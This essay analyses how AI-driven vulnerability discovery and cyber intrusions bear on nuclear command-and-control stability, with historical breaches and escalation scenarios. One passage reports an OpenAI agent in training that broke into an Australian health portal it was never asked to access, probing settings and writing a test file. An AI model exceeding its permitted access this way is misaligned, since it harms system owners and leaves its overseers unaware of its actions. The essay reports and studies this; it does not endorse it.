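A widely quoted remark by an American senator seemed to show that AI had already overcome these obstacles. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the most advanced models should have to be tested before release. He said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and cited as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command.

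The remark spread after *The Economist* quoted it, and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that there was no outside intrusion. Warner was describing an internal test in which red teams reportedly used Mythos to probe government networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be "a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats.

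KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carries a more limited account, which an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press on June 23. Anthropic had tested Mythos with American intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, its program for helping defenders secure critical software. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

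The official distinguished finding the flaws in hours from using them in hours, but did not say that the model had failed to exploit them. Warner was passing on a conversation and may have compressed it, or the model may have exploited some of the flaws later or with human help. Nobody has published enough to decide between these possibilities.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* points out that the identity of the systems is also secret. "Classified systems" can include office networks and intelligence databases, and there is no public evidence that NC3 was among the systems tested. Outsiders also don't know whether the testers started inside the networks. If they did, the model skipped the step that an air gap makes hardest, which is getting in.

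The test is still relevant to nuclear command because many ordinary military networks feed into NC3 or could connect to it, and the same government builds and guards both. If a model found serious flaws within hours in systems the NSA helps protect, it would be surprising if the newer digital parts of NC3 had none. Because the government learned about the flaws from its own testers, it had a chance to repair them first.

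### Finding flaws first

AI increases the advantage that the owner of a nuclear command system has over an intruder. The owner has the code, the designs and a working copy, and can use a model to search them for flaws before the system goes into service. An attacker has to obtain all of this secretly. Flaws found at this stage are much easier to fix, because engineers can change the design without taking a working system off alert. The software for the Sentinel missile and parts of China's warning system are still at an early enough stage for this kind of search.

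Large-scale searches for vulnerabilities have already begun in civilian software. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* links to a report that Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. Somebody has to confirm and fix such findings, and software makers have been doing so faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne reports that major companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in October 2026.

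Formal verification offers stronger assurance than searching for flaws, which can always miss some. Engineers state precisely what a program must always or never do, then write a mathematical proof that it meets this requirement. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike ordinary tests, which try only some inputs, the proof covers every input within its stated scope.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI may be changing that. In October 2026, Anthropic reported machine-checked security proofs. Such a proof might show, for example, that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error.

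Such a proof would rule out only one kind of failure, in one program, for inputs of limited size. It would not cover a faulty chip, a flaw in an unverified part of the system, or false data from a sensor that there is good reason to trust. If the engineers wrote down the wrong requirement, the computer would still accept a valid proof that the program met it.

For nuclear command, even narrow proofs could be valuable. An analysis of AI in NC3 in The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is not enough, because decision-makers need guarantees about the worst case. That argument is about AI systems, but it applies at least as well to the program that checks whether a launch order is genuine. That program is small and has a well-defined job, so it is a better candidate for proof than the software that merges data from hundreds of sensors.

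Proofs might also shorten the slow certification of changed systems. After a repair, a computer could recheck the existing proofs, or AI could adapt them, and engineers could focus their tests on what the proofs don't cover. But certifying authorities would first have to accept proofs as evidence, and old equipment often lacks the precise documentation that proofs require.

### When one side repairs slowly

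Faster discovery helps a defender only if repairs follow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a defender needs 12 months to find a flaw and another 24 months to repair it, while an attacker needs 24 months to find it. The attacker can use the flaw for 12 months, from month 24 until the repair in month 36.

Now suppose AI lets the defender find the flaw in one month and the attacker in two, but the repair still takes 24 months. The attacker can use the flaw from month 2 until month 25. The window has nearly doubled to 23 months, even though the defender found the flaw first and AI shortened both searches by the same proportion. If the defender could cut the repair to six months, the window would shrink to five months. A company that repairs flaws within a week would have had no window in either case.

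When attackers and defenders have equally good AI, defenders who are slow to repair flaws become more vulnerable. The owners of most nuclear command systems are probably slow, because they must test every change while keeping the network running. Civilian repairs may even increase the risk. When a software maker releases a fix for a component that a military network also uses, attackers can use the fix to work out roughly where the flaw was. The flaw remains in the military network until certifiers approve the change.

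While waiting for a fix, operators who know about a flaw can disconnect the affected link, watch it more closely or require a second check on anything that arrives over it. Secrecy also slows an attacker's search for flaws in custom-built systems, a delay the example above leaves out.

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes a general patching gap, because finding and exploiting flaws is much easier than repairing them. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computer, but a defender's agent that cuts a suspicious connection by mistake may cause the disruption the intruder wanted. On a nuclear network, that mistake could cut missile crews off from their commanders.

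Attacks on ordinary organizations give some evidence of AI's effects so far. In September 2026, three months after the American, British and allied intelligence services warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24 the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were combining cheap, capable open models with security-testing software to exploit weaknesses that were not new.

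Those attackers were mostly doing familiar things faster, against organizations that had neglected basic security. Attacking a nuclear command network would be very different. The attacks still suggest that the best model isn't necessary, and that restricting Mythos will not limit the ability to a few groups. In June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its latest models from foreign nationals and the company disabled them for everyone, more than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The order was meant to slow attackers, but according to Straight Arrow it also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was measuring the danger.

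Access to good models could matter more between nuclear rivals. A state that can search its own networks with the strongest AI and repair them quickly will be harder to attack than one that relies on weaker models or has few engineers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed about AI and nuclear deterrence, warn that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states have time to adapt. Such a window might last only until the weaker state catches up, and that state might expect its rival to act before then.

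However, making it easier to interfere with a rival's nuclear forces does not give a government a reason to do so. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but considers it unlikely to change their basic goals. Governments that already wanted to interfere may now try more often, and other intruders may get into nuclear systems without aiming at them.

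### Confidence without a break-in

AI could also make leaders less sure of their own command systems even when no intruder has entered them. When the Linux project repairs a thousand flaws in a month, Linux becomes safer, but its users also learn that it was less safe than they had believed. An official who reads such reports may reasonably wonder what a similar search would find in the nuclear network. If a search found hundreds of flaws, repairing them would make the network safer, but the official would have more to worry about until the repairs were finished.

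A clean test result may not stay valid for long either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so a defender who had tested that network with it alone would have had some reason to think it secure. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, got through in every completed run. A commander who certifies a nuclear network against today's models can say little about whether it would withstand those that appear in six months, and an adversary may already have a model that nobody has announced. The yearly assessment that American law requires could therefore be out of date within months.

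Exaggerated claims could do some of the same damage. For the twelve days between Warner's remark and the official's correction, anyone who took Warner literally would have believed that an American company had a tool that could break into secret government networks within hours. Russian or Chinese officials might have concluded that American networks were weak and that the United States could use the same tool on theirs. There is no public evidence that any of them did. But foreign governments follow the public statements of the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and they could easily dismiss a correction by an unnamed official as damage control.

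AI can also reduce an attacker's confidence, which is good for stability. An attacker who has prepared a secret way into a rival's network has to assume that the rival is searching the network with models that improve every few months. The way in may disappear without warning, and the attacker may not find out until they try to use it. A leader considering a disarming first strike would have even less reason to rely on that access.

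Doubt restrains a government that is thinking about attacking, but it may lead a government that fears attack to raise alert levels or loosen control over its weapons. Both kinds of doubt can affect the same leaders, since every nuclear power is a possible attacker and target. Proofs and quick repairs can do more than searches alone to raise a defender's confidence and lower an attacker's. But a government can rarely publish the details that would convince outsiders, so its rivals may still believe that its network is weaker than it is.

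## Spying or preparing to attack: why intrusions are misread

Defenders who search their networks with better AI will probably find more intruders, and someone then has to judge whether each one was spying or preparing to attack. The traces in the network often fit either explanation.

### One break-in, two uses

An intruder who can remotely send commands to a compromised network may need only a few to switch from espionage to attack. An account that can read a database can often change or delete it too.

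Preparing a cyberattack, like spying, consists largely of gathering information. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) quotes the Pentagon's 2010 definition of such preparation, which includes identifying data, network configurations and physical structures, and securing future access. The Pentagon classes this work as "non-intelligence" because it serves a later military operation. A defender who sees an intruder copying a network diagram can't see the orders that would show whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

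An intruder's purpose can also change. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, hackers spent a long time studying the power companies' networks, and there is some evidence that they began as spies and only later decided to attack. If so, a defender who correctly identified them as spies at the start would have had to revise that judgment later.

Investigators have some clues to an intruder's intent. An intrusion that began just before a crisis may be meant to influence it. An intruder who made little effort to hide may have planned to act soon. Small test attacks, or a sudden increase in messages between the malware and its operators, may also point to an attack. But routine spying can produce the same increase in traffic, and an attack can come without any of these signs.

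*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) explains that technical analysis is of limited help in telling spying from preparation for an attack. Working out what a piece of malware can do may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if engineers establish that it can only copy files, someone could use the same flaw to install destructive malware until the engineers find and close that flaw.

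A government that breaks into a rival's network can't easily show that it is only spying. Admitting to the intrusion would help the rival remove it, and a promise only to spy would carry little weight because the government could change its mind without the rival noticing.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind even though nobody wants a war. Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in a 2017 book. A review by Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, divides the argument into three parts:

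1. A government that wants the option of a cyberattack has to break in well before it needs to use it, because it must tailor the attack to the target. In an operation called Nitro Zeus, American hackers entered Iran's financial, transportation and air defense systems in case nuclear diplomacy failed.
2. A government that only wants to defend itself has reason to break in too. An excerpt from Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, describes how the NSA got into five computers that Chinese hackers were using to launch their operations. It learned whom they planned to target next and obtained the source code of their tools, which helped it block later intrusions.
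3. The target of an intrusion can't tell which of these motives lies behind it, and information gathered for defense would be useful in an attack anyway. The target therefore assumes a threat and has more reason to break into the other side's networks, which starts the cycle again.

In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had discovered the NSA's operation against their hackers. The Americans saw the operation as defense, but to the Chinese it would have been an intrusion by the world's most capable cyber power.

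Kello adds that the cyber version of the dilemma is harder to ease because a state usually can't learn what a rival's cyber weapons can do without breaking into the rival's networks, which is the behavior that causes the alarm. In the older version, states could use satellites to watch each other's troops, so they knew roughly what a rival could do even when they doubted its intentions.

Moonlight Maze, an episode from the late 1990s, followed much of this pattern. Russian hackers got into unclassified American networks, and the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told congressional committees that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The US government responded by hacking into Russian computers to learn more.

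### Acton on nuclear networks

Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, applies the argument to nuclear command. States have good defensive reasons to spy on each other's command networks, because each wants to know whether its rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons. High-resolution satellites in low orbit can't watch one place continuously, but an intruder in a command network might be able to track the rival's forces all the time. This information is most valuable in a crisis, which is also when discovery of the intrusion would cause the most alarm.

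Even if the target is certain that an intruder is only spying, it may worry that the stolen data shows where its mobile missiles are, which would help an enemy destroy them. Satellite surveillance raises the same worry, but a government rarely learns whether its camouflage has worked. If it finds a spy in its network, it knows that at least some of its defenses have failed.

A target that is unsure of an intruder's purpose may mistake spying for an attack, and Acton expects the consequences to depend on who is spying on whom. Chinese or Russian leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to take away their ability to retaliate, which would put pressure on them to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. American leaders are more confident that their forces would survive, so they would be more likely to see an intrusion as the prelude to a nuclear strike. For example, they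 might think that Russia was interfering with early warning to weaken American missile defenses, which use the same data. American policy at the time explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

A government's alarm at an intrusion would also depend on how secure it had thought its network was. Acton quotes three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who wrote that Russia's strategic command systems are isolated and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks." Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyze the whole command system. An intrusion would confirm Rogov's fears, but it might shock officials more if they had believed the three experts.

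A government could also wrongly conclude that it has been hacked without finding an intruder. Operators may be quick to blame hackers for an equipment failure if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. The false suspicion could persist because there is no set point at which it would be disproved, as there is with a false warning of a missile attack when no missiles arrive.

### The same evidence in peacetime and in a crisis

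Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a leader's earlier beliefs matter. In an example with invented figures, a rival is either preparing to attack a network or only spying on it, and defenders find an intruder in a communications center. They had a 60 percent chance of finding one if the rival was preparing an attack and a 20 percent chance if it was only spying, so the discovery is three times as likely in the first case.

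The leader initially puts the probability that the rival is preparing an attack at 5 percent in peacetime and 40 percent in a crisis.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack preparation, before the find | 5% | 40% |
| Attack preparation and a find | 5% × 60% = 3% | 40% × 60% = 24% |
| Spying and a find | 95% × 20% = 19% | 60% × 20% = 12% |
| Attack preparation, after the find | 3 ÷ 22 = 14% | 24 ÷ 36 = 67% |

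In peacetime, the leader should still think spying is much more likely than attack preparation. In a crisis, attack preparation becomes twice as likely as spying, a probability of 67 percent, even though the engineers have found the same thing. To reach 67 percent in peacetime, the find would have to be 38 times as likely if the intruder were preparing an attack as if it were spying, and investigators rarely have evidence that strong.

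The crisis figure of 67 percent may be too high. Buchanan and Cunningham expect defenders to find more intruders in a crisis because they search harder, and a hard search also turns up spies who have been there for years. Suppose defenders would find the intruder 90 percent of the time if the rival was preparing an attack and 60 percent of the time if it was spying. Finding an intruder would then raise the probability of attack preparation from 40 percent to only 50 percent, because the discovery is only one and a half times as likely if the rival is preparing an attack. A leader who did not allow for the harder search would overestimate that probability.

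Leaders may also misjudge how unusual an intrusion is. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that something cyber specialists consider routine may alarm senior officials, and the specialists may not be in the room to explain it. Emotion could also affect how leaders respond. They cite the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that fear tends to make people cautious, while anger makes them more willing to take risks.

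Even if the 67 percent figure were correct, it would be the probability that the rival is preparing an attack, not that it has decided to carry one out. The United States, for example, prepared Nitro Zeus in case diplomacy with Iran failed. A leader who treats preparation as a decision to attack makes a mistake separate from any error about the intruder's purpose.

### Two breaches at the warhead agency

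Hackers have broken into the networks of NNSA, the agency that builds and maintains American warheads, at least twice. NNSA doesn't transmit launch orders, so neither case was a breach of nuclear command.

The first became public in December 2020. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that it was part of a larger operation against several federal agencies. The hackers had exploited software from SolarWinds. Lowry (2020) reproduces Politico's list of the networks they reached, which includes the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories and NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and materials.

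While the investigation was still under way, the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) said the malware was only in business networks and had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including NNSA's. Officials read the breach as spying. The blogger Dissent's *Nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyber onslaught* quotes Politico, which described the breach as part of an "extensive espionage operation".

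Officials could have read the breach more suspiciously, because business networks can hold staff names, travel plans and correspondence with suppliers, all of which would help someone plan sabotage. If the breach had been discovered during a confrontation with Russia over a NATO country, they might have given more weight to the transport office being on the list.

In July 2025 hackers breached NNSA again, this time through a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. The Energy Department confirmed that the flaw began to affect it on July 18, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person with knowledge of the breach who said the hackers were not known to have obtained any sensitive or classified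 information. Other parts of the Energy Department were also affected.

Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaw since as early as July 7 and that it was still investigating others. But NNSA was one of hundreds of victims (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The hackers may have entered every vulnerable system they could find rather than choosing this one for its connection with nuclear weapons. Cyber Daily called the episode a "cyber crime wave", so for a few days readers could take the breach for either ordinary crime or the work of Chinese hackers. In public, the department treated the breach as a security incident, not as a sign of a coming attack.

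### Volt Typhoon

American agencies came to a very different conclusion about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024 they judged "with high confidence" that it was getting into position to disrupt American infrastructure. Their reasons are in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian agency that protects American infrastructure from hackers.

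The group had entered networks in communications, energy, transportation and water, including on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. Once inside, it did little except study the networks and make sure it could come back. Security companies observed that it didn't take data out as a spy normally would. A water company also has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to steal. In some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

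The TSA (2024), the American transportation security agency, described this as a change in Chinese strategy from a focus on espionage towards preparing for possible disruption, partly to "impede military readiness" in a major crisis. The assessment had not changed by May, when The Washington Times (2026) reported on a new government web page about the threat.

The case shows that defenders can sometimes distinguish attack preparation from espionage. But much of the evidence came from the choice of targets, which would be a far weaker clue in a nuclear command network because both spies and saboteurs would value access to it. The agencies also compared intrusions at many organizations, some going back years. An official who finds one intruder in one nuclear network during a crisis would have no other intrusions to compare it with and no time for a similar investigation.

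### Intruders no government sent

Officials can also blame a rival government for an intrusion by someone else. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, the Pentagon discovered that someone had broken into military networks, including some used for logistics. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. General John Campbell of the Joint Staff worried that disabling part of the system would disrupt a deployment. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

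Kello criticizes Buchanan's book for paying too little attention to private hackers. They can confuse the signals that governments send each other in a crisis and make it harder to establish who was behind an attack. A criminal gang looking for money might break into a defense supplier's network without knowing what the supplier makes. Lindsay agrees that low-level hacking is more likely to be misattributed, but he thinks its consequences are usually smaller unless it coincides with a crisis.

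China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks, so malware found there during a crisis with one of them might belong to another. Identifying the culprit takes time, and Acton thinks leaders under pressure might assume it was the state they were already confronting. In the crisis example, the 67 percent figure applies only if the rival is the intruder. If there is a 30 percent chance that it is someone else, the probability that the rival planted the malware to prepare an attack falls to 47 percent.

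A third state might also want to provoke a conflict between two rivals. It could plant malware in one rival's systems that resembled the other's and let the victim find it, which would be much easier than disabling anything. During the Cold War, some strategists similarly feared that China might fire missiles at one or both superpowers to start a war between them. Acton calls that fear absurd, since even a bystander would suffer from such a war. He is more concerned that a third state spying for its own purposes could set off an escalation by accident. He also acknowledges that leaders may respond less forcefully if they know they might have the wrong culprit.

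Some intruders are now AI agents that nobody ordered to break in. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for health spending figures run by another agency, Services Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorized access took place during internal training and evaluation.

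The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was "not particularly sensitive". But an investigator who did not know of OpenAI's involvement would have seen an intruder exploit a flaw, study the system's settings and check that it could write to the disk, much as a saboteur might at the start of an attack.

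It took months for anyone to explain what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it was sent.

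Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that even after the email, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI. Marles said the agent "wasn't asked to" do what it did.

The portal was open to the public and, in Marles's words, not behind "a particularly high fence", so the case is no evidence that an agent could wander into a nuclear command network. An agent could more plausibly wander into an ordinary military network or a supplier's systems. If a foreign government found an American company's agent there during a crisis and demanded an explanation, the US government might honestly deny involvement because it didn't know about the intrusion, and the company might not know either.

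Intelligence services that use AI agents could have the same problem with their own operations. An agent told only to copy files might change something while doing so, and the victim would see evidence of an attack that no one had ordered.

### Why governments usually put up with spying

The main counterargument is that governments have long lived with spying. Buchanan himself writes that "all nations spy, and all nations know this." Governments complain, expel the intruder and go on spying themselves. After a Russian intrusion in 2015, Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said that whatever the motive, it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks." The United States repelled the intruders without going to war.

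Volt Typhoon is stronger evidence, since American agencies were confident that its intrusions were preparation for an attack. They published warnings, told companies how to search for the group and disrupted a network of hijacked devices that it used to hide. A government that believes a rival is preparing an attack doesn't have to use force. It may think the attack would do only limited damage, or that the threat of retaliation will deter the rival. Buchanan and Cunningham add that leaders who consider the threat serious may still hold back because the dispute isn't worth a war or because they would lose one. Uncertainty about the intruder's purpose can even help moderates in the government argue for restraint.

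Spying can also reassure the government that does it. Suppose the leader in the crisis example has a source inside the rival's networks and learns that its nuclear forces are at their normal level of alert. If this lowers the starting probability of attack preparation from 40 to 20 percent, the same discovery raises it to 43 percent instead of 67.

But spying benefits the spy and alarms the target if it discovers the operation. The target can also feed the spy false information, so reassuring evidence from inside a rival's network may be what the rival wanted the spy to see. If states pledged not to attack nuclear command networks but still allowed spying on them, defenders would still have to distinguish spying from preparing to attack.

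The evidence that states tolerate intrusions comes mostly from peacetime and from networks that don't carry nuclear orders. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States had not been through a military crisis with China or Russia since the major powers began building up their cyber forces in the mid-2000s. They concluded that leaders might well choose not to escalate in a future crisis between the United States and China. But they noted that the two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents, and they found no evidence that China had carefully assessed the risk that an intrusion would be misread.

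## When conventional and nuclear forces share the same networks

An intruder's purpose is even harder to judge in a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Schneider warns that an attack meant only to win a conventional battle may also cripple nuclear command. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) explains how such an attack, which he calls "incidental", could turn a conventional war nuclear.

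*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018), a summary of that article, gives four reasons for the growing danger. Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles can reach more of the systems that nuclear command depends on. Those systems have become digital, and in the United States budget cuts have left fewer backups. More of them now serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war also appear to place more emphasis on attacking the other side's sensors and communications.

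### Which systems do both jobs

According to *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), the United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars also alert defenses against conventional missiles. Hardened U.S. communications satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional missions. Russia and China have disclosed less, but Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, and Chinese air-defense radars help protect both nuclear and conventional forces. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Conventional and nuclear command networks may both connect to these weapons (Acton, 2020).

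However, an enemy has a conventional military reason to attack only some warning sensors. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that of the large American warning radars, only the one at Fylingdales in Britain was likely to matter much in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. Russian and Chinese warning radars generally could not detect the conventional weapons the United States had at the time.

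Long-range hypersonic gliders are largely invisible to warning radars, and satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventionally armed gliders, Russian and perhaps Chinese warning satellites would become useful in a conventional war, and American commanders would have a reason to attack them.

### When the United States is the target

Suppose Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe and American defenses are shooting them down. Russia might attack the American warning system to help its missiles get through. But that system also guides the defense of the American homeland against a small nuclear strike, so officials in Washington might conclude that such a strike was coming. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning."

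A second mechanism could put pressure on American leaders even if none of them expected a nuclear attack. American strategy aims to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and shooting down as many of the rest as possible. To have any chance of success, the military needs intelligence to locate mobile missiles and warning data to guide interceptors. If China began to disable the systems that provide this information, American leaders might fear that the "damage-limitation window" was closing, and that by the time the war turned nuclear it would be too late to limit the damage.

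Better information about China's intentions would not remove this pressure. American leaders could correctly believe that China wanted only to win the conventional war and still feel they had to act soon.

In either case, the United States might use nuclear weapons, most likely a few of them to frighten the enemy into backing down. Acton thinks lesser steps are more probable, such as threatening nuclear use if the attacks continued or launching conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China. If Washington had previously avoided striking the interior to keep the war limited, those strikes could be a dangerous escalation.

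### When Russia or China is the target

The third mechanism is crisis instability. The United States might destroy Russia's warning radars because they could help Russia target American satellites. Russian leaders would then lose part of the system they need to detect a nuclear attack, and might expect strikes on their missiles next.

Russia and China already worry that the United States could disarm them with conventional weapons alone. Acton and colleagues explain that both governments doubt the United States would believe a threat to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, and fear that American missile defenses would stop any weapons that survived. The United States has little fear of being disarmed this way, so it would probably react to attacks on its own systems for the other two reasons.

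Either country could respond by dispersing its mobile missiles. Dispersal protects the missiles, but American analysts may see it as preparation to fire them. If Russia lost its warning satellites, it might also begin the launch sequence for its ICBMs, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars detected an attack or were destroyed. Acton and colleagues expect Russia to use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and then probably in a limited way.

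China's plans for retaliation affect how strong this mechanism would be. Temporarily losing early warning is tolerable for a government that intends to ride out an attack, but not for one that relies on launch on warning. In 2019, Acton expected that a Chinese move to launch on warning would make American attacks on shared Chinese sensors more dangerous. The Pentagon says China has since made that move.

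### Talmadge on a war with China

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, studied the Chinese case in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) and updated her analysis for a congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021). She uses the term "conventional counterforce" for using conventional weapons to destroy, degrade or endanger a state's nuclear arsenal. She thinks the United States would very probably do this to China in a major war, whether or not it meant to.

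China's medium-range DF-21 missile comes in nuclear and conventional versions. Separate brigades appear to operate the two versions in different places, but the brigades belong to the same bases and may share roads, supply depots and some command networks. Even if the networks are separate, American planners might be unable to tell them apart. Nuclear and conventional forces are even harder to distinguish with the DF-26, which can reach Guam, because its crews can reportedly swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one quickly. Any attack on its launchers is therefore also an attack on nuclear-capable weapons.

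China uses the same onshore very-low-frequency transmitters to reach both its attack submarines and its nuclear missile submarines. The transmitters are large, fixed and easy to locate by their signals, and the US Navy would very likely want to disable them to win a naval battle. Disabling them would cut China's leaders off from their missile submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would also leave the missile submarines without escorts, and destroying air defenses near the coast would open routes for bombers to reach nuclear targets.

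None of these losses would disarm China, which keeps ICBMs far inland. But Talmadge worries that Chinese leaders, who would have poor information about their own forces by then, might look at the losses together and conclude that the United States was going after the whole arsenal. They might then use a nuclear weapon against an American air base, or explode one at sea as a warning.

Her historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, then became convinced on three occasions that an attack was imminent. Once they suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. They put China's nuclear forces on alert, although archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to attack. The episode shows how quickly fear can replace confidence, but it ended in negotiations.

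Talmadge calls the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms, and says the idea that China might use nuclear weapons in a limited way to end a war is her own deduction. Chinese experts often say their country would not bargain in this way. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied to her in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), published online by the company Arcanum. He objected that she assumes an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault and ignores a very high nuclear threshold. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in *International Security*, examines use-or-lose pressure, unauthorized or accidental use, and damage limitation, and rates the risk of a major conventional war turning nuclear inadvertently as "extremely low".

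China's arsenal has also grown since Talmadge testified. A larger force is harder to destroy, so the loss of some missiles should alarm China less, and American attacks on individual launchers may have become less dangerous. But if China now relies more on launch on warning, attacks on its radars and data links may have become more dangerous, because the loss of sensors should alarm it more.

### A cyberattack during a war over Taiwan

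The mechanisms could occur in sequence, as in a hypothetical conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan. China wants its missiles to get past the defenses of the American air base on Guam. Those defenses receive early alerts from satellites through a processing center in the United States. Chinese hackers who entered the center's network before the war now delay and corrupt the alerts for the western Pacific.

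Early-warning satellites, ground stations and the links between them are realistic targets. Air University's *Phase One Blinding the Eagle*, an American exercise written as a Chinese plan for a war over Taiwan in 2027, includes them among its targets.

The same center processes data on launches from China's ICBM fields. The hackers meant to leave that data alone, but they didn't fully understand the software, so some ICBM warnings become unreliable too. American officers still have their radars, but they might learn of an ICBM launch about ten minutes later than usual, and without dual phenomenology to confirm it.

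Meanwhile, China is moving its DF-26 launchers to fire at Guam and dispersing its mobile ICBMs to protect them. Each move can be explained without any plan for a nuclear attack. But together with the warning failure, they also fit preparations for a limited nuclear strike, and Washington may mistake them for that. Even officials who read the moves correctly may worry about losing track of the ICBMs they would need to destroy in a nuclear war.

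The president rejects nuclear use and orders conventional strikes on the cyber unit's headquarters and on anti-satellite sites far inland. The strikes also damage a communications center that serves Chinese missile brigades. China's leaders had intended a limited operation against the defenses of one island. Now they have lost contact with some of their nuclear forces and must decide whether the Americans did this on purpose.

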